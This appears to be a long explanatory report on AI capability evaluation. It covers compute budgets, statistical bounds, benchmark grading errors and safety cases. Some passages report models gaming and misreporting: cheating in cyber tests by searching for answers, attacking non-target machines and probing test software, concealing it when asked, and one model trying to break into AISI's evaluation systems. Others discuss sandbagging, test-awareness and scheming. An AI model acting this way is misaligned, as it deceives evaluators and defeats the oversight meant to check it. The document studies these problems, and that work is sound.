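Any large enough disturbance can change a model's answers, so researchers compare an intervention with a random one of the same size. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used probes to find directions that encode positions in a hierarchy, such as a node's depth in a tree. They first checked that the probes outperformed probes tested on shuffled labels, then removed those directions from the activations. On school mathematics problems that the models had originally solved, the loss of accuracy was as follows.

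| Model | Probe's directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 33.77 points | 6.23 points |
| Reasoning model | 5.49 points | 2.75 points |

The result for the chat model is strong evidence that these directions matter. But in the reasoning model, removing random directions as a control did half as much damage as removing these directions.

Removing random directions is a fairly weak comparison, because many directions in a network are barely active. For a stricter one, Dawes and colleagues used a task that involved finding paths through trees and removed the directions in which activations varied most during reasoning. This reduced accuracy about as much as removing the probe's directions did. Some of the damage may therefore come from disrupting highly active parts of the network rather than from losing information about the hierarchy.

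Claims about latent capabilities usually rely on the opposite kind of experiment, in which researchers add something, such as a vector, and the model begins to succeed. As with fine-tuning, a better control than a random vector is to apply the whole procedure, including the training of the vector, to a model that lacks the capability. A random vector isn't sufficient because a vector trained to produce right answers will probably do better than a random one even when the model contributes very little.

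Using one fixed vector for many questions with different answers also helps. A vector that raises accuracy on 1,000 new sums can't contain all 1,000 answers, though it could supply a step that the sums share, such as carrying. Patching in activations from a successful run on the same question is the riskiest method, because those activations may already contain the answer.

A lack of effect can mislead researchers too. If a model has two circuits that can each carry a one in addition, switching off either alone will leave the answer unchanged, and researchers may conclude that neither matters. They would have to switch off both at once to see the effect. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that certain neurons are responsible for carrying. The same neurons often help to represent several unrelated things, so damaging them may impair addition for reasons that have little to do with carrying.

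A mechanism found on one set of tasks may not be the one the model uses elsewhere. Dawes and colleagues trained their probes on trees with one or two levels below the root and tested them on trees with three or four. The probe for the distance between two nodes still worked well. The probe for depth did much worse, and its estimates had a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3 with the true depth. It may have detected something that coincides with depth only in small trees.

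### Whether testers need to look inside

Voudouris and colleagues hold that measuring a disposition is "logically independent" of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. Harding and Sharadin think behaviour always has more than one possible explanation, so deciding what a model is trying to do "may require looking inside the model". They add that looking inside may be appropriate when a model attempts a task on only a few questions. Testers could then define success partly by the model's internal states, such as whether it represents the relevant properties of the question.

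The two positions are compatible when the question is how well a model performs on tasks that testers can give it. Three-digit sums will probably reveal even whether a model has memorised two-digit sums or calculates them, so testers can find this out without looking inside the network.

Harding and Sharadin's point matters more when the decisive test is too dangerous to run. Voudouris and colleagues propose estimating a dangerous capability from harmless tasks, but this works only if the model handles both kinds of task in much the same way, which scores on the harmless tasks can't establish. Interventions could provide some evidence. For example, researchers might find a component that a model needs for planning ordinary chemistry, and correctly predict how much switching it off would impair planning in several other harmless subjects. They would then have some reason to expect the model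 to use the same component for dangerous chemistry, although it could still have a separate mechanism.

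## How measured capability depends on the compute budget

The invented model solved 31 tasks with one attempt at each and 47 with ten, but ten attempts used about ten times as much compute as one. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation a system uses while it works on a task, as distinct from the compute used to train it. Testers usually measure it in tokens and stop the system when it reaches a limit. The limit made little difference to older models because they soon got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that since about November 2025 the best models have been able to make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as cybersecurity tests usually allowed.

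### Long runs and repeated attempts

A system can use compute serially, in one long run, or in parallel, in several independent attempts. A long run lets an agent explore, test a partial solution and correct its mistakes. When the record of the run gets too long for the model's input, the scaffold can replace the older part with a summary written by the model, which is called compaction. Parallel attempts don't use each other's results, but under pass@k a task counts as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds.

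Suppose a long run costs $10 and succeeds half the time, while a short run costs $1. Ten short runs are better than the long one if each succeeds more than about 6.7% of the time, because 1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 is about 0.5. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) makes such comparisons with the quantity

−ln(1 − p) / c,

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and c is its cost. The method with the higher value gives the better chance of success for the same money.

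But if a task takes more steps than a short run allows, the short run's chance of success, p, is zero, and repeating it doesn't help. This seems to be common in agents' work. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful runs at the same task tend to need a similar number of tokens, which makes one long run quite different from many short ones.

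### Why a capped score is a lower bound

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, plot a model's score against the number of tokens t that each run may use. Their formula is

S(t) = (1/N) Σ s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t),

where N is the number of runs, s_i is the score that run i eventually earns, and κ_i is the number of tokens it has used when it first earns that score. The last factor is 1 if κ_i is no greater than t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that three of five runs at a task succeed, after 400,000, 3 million and 20 million tokens. The model then scores 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million.

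A score calculated this way can't fall as the budget grows, so apart from luck in a small sample, the score at one budget is a lower bound on the score at any larger one. If the score has levelled off by the time the test stops, it may be close to its final value. If it is still rising, it probably understates what the model would do with more tokens.

The lower bound depends on the scoring rule. A run counts as a success if the model submits a correct answer at any point, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. An attacker can often see whether an exploit has worked, but a patient with a medical question usually can't tell which of several answers is right. Under ordinary scoring, more compute can even lower accuracy. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*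 (2026) notes that higher reasoning effort did so in most runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents.

### What happened when AISI raised the limits

McFadyen and most of her co-authors work at AISI. They tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. Each model ran five times on every task in each of two conditions. In one, the model was told whether each answer it submitted was right (or, on HealthBench, the answer's score); in the other, only that the answer had been saved. The models could use compaction and submit up to 999 answers per run. The table gives the average gain when the budget rises from the top of the usual range to AISI's limit.

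| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

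The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than the others because it comes from only 12 tasks, and the gain varied widely between models.

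On HealthBench, the clearest case of a plateau, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, although the limit was more than 600 times higher. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

A plateau in one way of using compute doesn't rule out gains from another. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten independent runs, the chance of at least one success rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did slightly worse with ten runs than with one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. A total such as "5 million tokens" is therefore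 an incomplete description of a budget unless the report also states how the tokens were divided among runs and what feedback the model received.

The study also drew on AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests, which brought the number of models to 12. These tests included 71 self-contained hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. In the results AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

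Later models have used even more tokens. In December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated network, in every completed run. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of those runs before they succeeded.

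### How the budget changes the measured rate of progress

AISI also expresses results as time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks at which the model has an 80% chance of success. AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the most capable models.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. Across AISI's hacking tasks and a set of software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the number of tokens needed for success rose roughly in line with the time a person would need. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this increase with task length from using more compute on the same task. A larger budget may simply let an agent finish.

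Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the budget also affected how fast measured progress was. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if horizons doubled every 80 days at the lower budget, they would double every 50 days at the higher one.

The evidence that the horizon rose is much stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 14 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight or more. In that earlier analysis, AISI kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens because without it the best models succeeded too often for their horizons to be calculated. The July estimate used a penalised statistical fit, which can produce a finite figure even when a model passes nearly every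 task, so its result may depend partly on the penalty.

### Metrics that include expenditure

In a July 2026 note on measuring agents, METR treats an agent's score as a function of the money, tokens or time it uses. If the score soon levels off as the budget grows, a single score at a reasonable budget is enough. If it doesn't, testers can report the budget needed to reach a chosen score or the gain from each further increase in budget. Another common choice is to report the score at the plateau, but that score isn't well defined if the curve never reaches one.

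METR also compares agents with people using an agent's expenditure horizon, the largest budget x at which the agent's score, s_A(x), is at least the human score, s_H(x). Suppose people can speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500 of their time, while an agent speeds it up by 2% for $1,000 and then can't improve it further. The agent's expenditure horizon is $5,000, because people also reach 2% at that budget and do better with more.

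METR (2026) tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. After more than $10,000 of spending, the estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. The estimate that a 1% improvement costs $2,500 when people do the work is rough, because it came from two interviews and a language model's judgements. In most runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, so a budget stated only in tokens would have left out most of the spending.

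AISI builds its curve of score against compute budget by reading the score at each budget off the same long runs. But METR points out that an agent that expects to work for a week may begin differently from one that expects to stop after a day. The early part of a long run may therefore understate how well the model would do if it were told it had a small budget.

### Trading training compute for later improvements

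Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an earlier attempt to put such gains on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques applied after the main training, such as prompting, tool use, scaffolds, fine-tuning and choosing among several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much training compute would have to increase to improve a benchmark score by the same amount. The estimate was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold for some.

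These figures come from a review of published results, and each applies to the tasks that a particular technique improved. A scaffold that improves performance on software tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would may not help at all in chemistry. The figures also don't show whether a technique revealed a capability or added one.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a more recent paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that making up for a tenfold reduction in training compute through inference alone takes about 25 times as much inference compute. Performance eventually levelled off for models from every release period in its data, so a larger inference budget can make up for a weaker model only to a limited extent. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any given inference budget.

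### Who can afford to find out

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run in its March study cost about $10, so running each of 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,550 per model. The price of the same number of tokens also varies widely between models. A 100-million-token run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

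Costs grow quickly when evaluators compare many models or repeat runs to measure reliability. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs, across nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, and that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. One evaluation on PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate research papers, costs about $9,500. Universities, journalists and even government institutes can run out of money before they have tried every technical option, which leaves much of the most informative testing to the companies that build the models.

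Testers can save some of this money. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends repeated testing once an estimate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, the tool saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and safety testers may care most about those tasks.

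Attackers may be able to spend far more than evaluators do. According to slides for a 2026 Stanford course, safety evaluations usually have a budget below $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million on inference, a difference of nearly 17 doublings. In an example from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. Another 17 doublings at that rate would take the success rate well past 100%, so the gain per doubling must shrink at some point, and low-budget tests don't show where.

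### Whether a capability has a value without a budget

Suppose model A solves 40% of a set of tasks with 1 million tokens per task and 45% with 50 million, while model B solves 30% and 60% with the same budgets. Which model is more capable depends on the budget. If B had scored higher at every budget, we could call it more capable at these tasks without specifying a budget. Noam Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single-number benchmarks obscure capability, and proposes plotting performance against compute instead.

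The descriptive view easily accommodates this dependence on the budget, because the budget is part of the protocol and so part of the claim. AISI words one of its results this way, as an 80% chance of success at 16-minute tasks "with 2.5M tokens per task". The drawback is that, on this view, A and B each have as many capabilities as there are budgets.

Realists can treat the whole curve as evidence of one disposition. On Voudouris and colleagues' account, the budget is one more feature of the situation, like the force of a blow, and a glass doesn't have a different fragility for every force. This works best for a single task. A smooth curve for a whole benchmark is weaker evidence, since it can arise from many separate tasks that each become solvable at a different budget. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, even as their average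 scores rose. Some of these declines may be noise, but improvement in a single ability would not make a model worse at any task.

Harding and Sharadin's account seems to let us say whether a model has a capability without specifying a compute budget, because it requires reliable success under only some set of conditions, and a large budget can be one of them. By that standard, a model that reliably completes a task with 50 million tokens can do it, even if it fails with 2.5 million. But the standard sets no limit on the budget. An agent that opens a four-digit lock by trying all 10,000 codes can open the lock. If a scaffold instead runs a model 10,000 times, and the model guesses a different code each time, the success is due mostly to the scaffold.

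The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its December results "a floor, not a ceiling". The floor is well defined, but there may be no useful ceiling. The success rate over unlimited independent attempts can't serve as one, because pass@k approaches 100% even for UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks tokens at random. The score at which serial runs plateau is a better candidate, but HealthBench shows that this plateau can depend on how the model uses its tokens.

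## What evidence supports "can" and "cannot"

A tester can show that a model can break into a computer network by finding one method that works reliably, but showing that it can't requires grounds for thinking that no method would work, including methods nobody has tried. "Cannot" is therefore much harder to support, except on the strict descriptive view, where "solved none of 100 tasks under this protocol" is as easy to check as "solved all of them". Testers have to check individual results before they argue for either claim, because a recorded success may not be genuine and a recorded failure may be the grader's mistake.

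### Successes that show less than they seem to

Sometimes a model succeeds because the answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *TheoPhysEval* by collecting 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with hard-to-guess answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 49, but the researchers can't rule out leaks because some of the experts had used AI tools while working out their solutions.

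Astra still solved 46 without web search. Many of the problems require formulas from particular papers, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the best models have memorised much of the physics literature. This hardly counts against the result, since physicists also rely on formulas they remember. Remembering the final answers would count against it, and testers could look for that by changing a number in the question, as in Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test.

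A model can also get the right answer in a way the task doesn't allow. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, calls this cheating, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to hack a simulated computer system, within set limits, and find a string of characters called a "flag". Models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that weren't the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

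AISI used a language model to search the run records for cheating and found attempts by every model it examined. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 |

These are lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some attempts. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, and AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how developers train a model.

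Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable because they didn't always admit it. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts for every capability evaluation they publish, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. That assurance depends on staff recognising cheating, which may get harder as models improve.

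One of the tests was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Testers could also include impossible tasks on purpose, because any success on one would have to come from cheating or faulty scoring.

How testers score cheating can greatly change the result. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were left out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. That takes skill, so the run was evidence of a capability, but not the one METR wanted to measure.

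### Failures that are the test's fault

One problem in a physics benchmark is to find the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P, with a fourth ball on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). The grading program gave this no credit, although the official answer, √6P/18, is the same quantity.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six benchmarks. On the three that drew on existing exercises and examinations, the auditors examined 152 apparent failures and attributed only four to errors by the model. The rest came from grading errors, wrong official answers or unclear questions. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, the model's published score was 32.3%. When the auditors worked out their own answers to 56 of the 70 problems, the model scored 82.6% on those 56, before anyone had corrected the questions.

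Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time. Another agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, failed one problem because it repeatedly reached its output limit, although it solved the same problem without web access.

However, checking only the failures tends to raise scores too much. For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues audited only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had got wrong on every attempt, so they would have missed questions on which a faulty key accepted a wrong answer. They also removed flawed questions from these benchmarks instead of repairing them. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116. The score rose because there were fewer questions, as the number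 of right answers fell from about 96 to 91. Removing a question with a wrong official answer is reasonable, but auditing some of the successes would make the new score more convincing.

### What 100 failures rule out

Suppose the grading is correct and a model has failed at a task 100 times. As in the formula for pass@k, independent attempts that each succeed with probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

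p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

A model with a success rate above about 3% would succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts more than 95% of the time. If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/n.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of seeing no success if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
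| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If the true success rate is 0.1% per attempt, a tester who makes 100 attempts will probably see no successes, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

It also matters whether the 100 attempts were at one task or 100 different tasks. If the model tries 100 tasks drawn at random from a larger set, once each, and fails them all, this puts an upper bound of 3% on its average success rate across the set. It might still succeed every time at 2% of the tasks.

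*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) suggests, as an example, a standard of 99% confidence that a model's success rate is below 0.1% on each task. Meeting it would take 4,603 attempts at each task with no successes. The paper also argues that realistic tests of manipulation need human participants, so the standard could require thousands of people for every task.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change our beliefs. Suppose we think it equally likely that a model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts or to 0.05%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful response, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

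(0.999/0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77,

which lowers its probability only from 50% to 44%. If the two possible rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower the probability of the higher one to about 7%. A test of this size can therefore provide good evidence about common harms, but very little about rare ones.

These bounds apply only to the method the testers used. In the formula, p is the chance of success with a particular prompt, scaffold and token limit, and a different method may have a different p. A password-locked model could fail 3,000 times without its password and then succeed on the first attempt with it. A model could also fail every attempt because the token limit is too low, then succeed with a higher limit.

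A better method can provide more evidence than thousands of repetitions. Suppose a skilled team would report success with 90% of models that have a dangerous capability and 10% of those that don't. If the team fails, the odds that the model has the capability fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence in the comparison between 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the team would report success with 85% of the models that lack the capability, its failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

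The 90% and 10% figures are invented, and real ones are as hard to obtain here as for fine-tuning. Repeated attempts by the same team may also add little evidence, because they could all fail for the same reason.

### When a finite test can certify a capability

Most capability claims cover many more tasks than anyone can test. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) works out when a limited number of tests can support such a claim. The paper assumes that the tester knows which tasks the claim covers and can choose each question based on earlier answers, but can't retrain the model or look inside it.

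If the claim is about a model's average performance on questions from a known source, a random sample is enough, however the model works. Claims about several sources, such as different groups of users, can require many more questions. With m unrelated sources, estimating the average for each one to within ε takes on the order of m/ε² questions, which is no better than testing every source separately. When the sources overlap, one question can count towards several averages, and the number needed is on the order of

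(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε².

Here δ is the chance of error the tester will accept, and V measures how badly a single pool of questions covers all the sources. If no two sources share a question, V is m − 1, and there is no overlap to reduce the number of questions needed. If each source draws evenly on half of one common pool, V is at most 1, and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of m.

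The paper's main negative result concerns claims about every task in a family. Suppose that each question is a string of n bits, and that a tester wants to know how many of the 2^n possible questions a model gets wrong, to within M. The theorem states that if the number of tests T satisfies

T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2),

no testing method can succeed with a probability of at least two-thirds for every model in a certain class. The class consists of all logic circuits up to a given size, which has to be at least some fixed multiple of n, and n must be large enough.

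To prove this, Wu and colleagues imagine a coin toss that selects either a perfect model or one that fails on 2M + 1 consecutive questions, starting at a random point. The condition on T means that the tests have at most a one in four chance of including any of those questions. If they include none, the tester sees the same perfect record from both models, and no estimate of the number of failures can be within M of both 0 and 2M + 1. The tester can't exclude the faulty model by assuming that the model is simple, because the faulty model only has to check whether a question lies between two limits.

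Adding two 32-bit numbers is a 64-bit question. By the same argument, a billion correct answers can't reliably distinguish a perfect model from one that fails on 4.6 billion pairs of numbers. The theorem rules out certifying that a model never fails from correct answers to only some of the questions. It doesn't undermine estimates of average accuracy, because those failures make up only about one pair in 4 billion.

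The proof also covers the opposite case, a model that fails on nearly all questions but succeeds on a small block of them, much like a password-locked model. Therefore, without further assumptions, testers who can only ask questions can't certify that a model never succeeds.

The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. Wu and colleagues prove it only for circuits, though they expect similar results for neural networks. Knowing more about the model can make certification easy. A parity function reports whether certain bits of its input contain an odd number of ones, and any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester knows that a model computes some parity function, testing it on 20 random inputs leaves only about a one in a million chance of missing a wrong one. For real models, such knowledge might come from interventions inside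 the network, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### A test score as a bound on risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model may not need a claim about everything the model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a way to find an upper limit on how badly particular models will score on a risk measure in one deployment. AISI describes its scores as a floor because a larger budget might raise them. The same score can still be an upper limit on risk in a deployment if nobody there will elicit better performance from the model than the testers did.

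Redwood Research divides an evaluation into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that a model inserts into company code each month. It then creates a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or includes easier parts of it, and elicits the best performance it can from the model. Finally, it uses the results to estimate a limit on the original measure.

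Suppose a company expects 10,000 attempts at misuse a month, and its red team (people who act as attackers) has failed in all 100 of its attempts. The upper bound of 3% would allow for 300 successful attacks a month. To lower the bound to one a month, the red team would have to fail about 30,000 times in a row.

Even this calculation assumes that the proxy task is no harder than the real one and that the red team is at least as capable as the attackers. Redwood Research thinks that 100 full-time contractors would probably outmatch the lone terrorists who might use a model, but not the whole community working on open models. The calculation also assumes that the conditions of the deployment stay the same. If the weights are secure, the developer can repeat the evaluation as elicitation methods improve and restrict the model if necessary, but it can't take back weights it has published.

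A further assumption is that the model won't do better in use than it did in the test. This may be false if the testers had too few demonstrations for fine-tuning, or if they demonstrated human methods that don't suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so copying the experts could make an agent worse. A model might also underperform deliberately, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, so its score might not be an upper bound on how well it performs in use.

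### Inability arguments in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, which is an argument that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. It starts with the easiest dangerous scenarios, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In one scenario, a model helps someone with technical skills but no security training to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer uses hacking puzzles to represent the attack, measures how well apprentices solve them without the model, and tests whether the model lets the untrained person match them.

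The argument works only if success on the puzzles predicts success in real attacks and the testers elicit enough of the model's ability. Under the template's strictest standard, testers keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little benefit. A state might still do better by training the model on a secret collection of software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting cautious thresholds. They assume three claims without evidence, including that they have identified all the main reasons testers might underestimate a model.

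The template treats each claim as either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could use probabilities. If an argument depends on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

Some arguments that a model cannot cause a harm rest on evidence that it lacks skills the harm requires. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* describes 16 tests of reasoning skills that a model would need for scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals. It concludes that a model which fails them is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. This approach is useful when testers can't safely test for the harm itself. But "almost certainly" is justified only if scheming requires those skills and the tests would detect them in a model that has them.

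Developers and evaluators have also been more cautious. In a report on the risks from Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) based two of its three main claims on the model's weak capabilities, but said it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of some of them. METR's own measurements were too uncertain to settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol would make fully automated AI research possible. METR concluded that it wouldn't, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable evidence that a model isn't far ahead of its predecessors, but it would be less convincing for a model close to making such research possible.

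In 2024, AISI thought that capability evaluations were enough to rule out certain severe risks, because the models of the time lacked the necessary capabilities. By August 2026, OpenAI had concluded that its Astra models "may have a critical level of cyber capability". A developer that concludes this can no longer make an inability argument, which requires claiming that the model lacks the capability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case for a coding agent that avoids this problem by relying on checks of the code the agent produces and on physical safeguards, neither of which depends on measuring the agent's capabilities.

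## How elicitation should be reported

When a red team fails to misuse a model, the failure is good evidence only if the team was skilled, tried enough methods and had enough compute. Readers can judge this only if the team reports what it did. Governments and researchers have published a good deal of guidance on what evaluators should record, but two audits from 2026 found that most published results omit much of this information.

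### The guidance and its legal status

In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on running automated benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and sets a deadline of 31 March for comments. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark Testing* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency wants evaluators to begin by documenting what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results.

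In November, NIST issued another draft, on uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people to do something. Comments are open until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "superintelligence". FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that NIST's centre for AI testing recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

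*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most detailed public advice on elicitation. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Best Practice* builds on NIST's draft and, like that draft, has no legal force. The Network wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It doesn't cover red-teaming or uplift studies, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents.

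The Network advises evaluators to record every change they make to a prompt or setting, the reason for it and its effect. They should also record the sampling settings, the amount of reasoning, the number of attempts, and whether safeguards were on. If they tried to get round the safeguards, they should describe how. The company that runs the model also matters, because two providers may offer the same weights with different limits on input length, or may store the weights less precisely to save money, which can reduce performance. A report that gives only the model's name may therefore fail to identify what the evaluators tested.

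The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding obligations of the EU's AI Act. As the Network notes, Appendix 3 of the code's chapter on safety and security requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must not come from a flaw in the test, it must hold outside the test, and other people must be able to obtain it again. A company could meet these requirements without telling the public which prompts it discarded, as long as it gave enough detail to whoever checks the work.

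AISI has a checklist for its own staff. Its researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study and make sure that no test data leaks into training. They report both negative and positive results internally, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

STREAM is a proposed, non-binding standard for how developers' model reports describe evaluations. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compare it with 14 other schemes for documenting models, data and tests. They judge that it covers part of what an evaluation report needs but doesn't provide a format for data from individual runs.

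### Why the final tasks must stay unseen

The Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators use an exploratory set of two to five tasks to try things by hand and read the answers closely. They use a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the tasks, to compare prompts and settings. The remaining 20% to 30% form the evaluation set, which they don't look at until they have chosen the final method. The invented team followed this scheme if it explored with 4 of its 400 tasks, tuned on 296 and kept 100 for evaluation.

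Choosing a prompt by its score on the final tasks inflates that score, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team writes 20 equally good prompts, each of which gives the model a 25% chance at every task. On 100 tasks, a typical prompt will score about 25, but the best of the 20 will score about 33 on average because of luck. If the team reports 33, about 8 of those points are due to luck, and the winning prompt's expected score on 100 new tasks is still 25.

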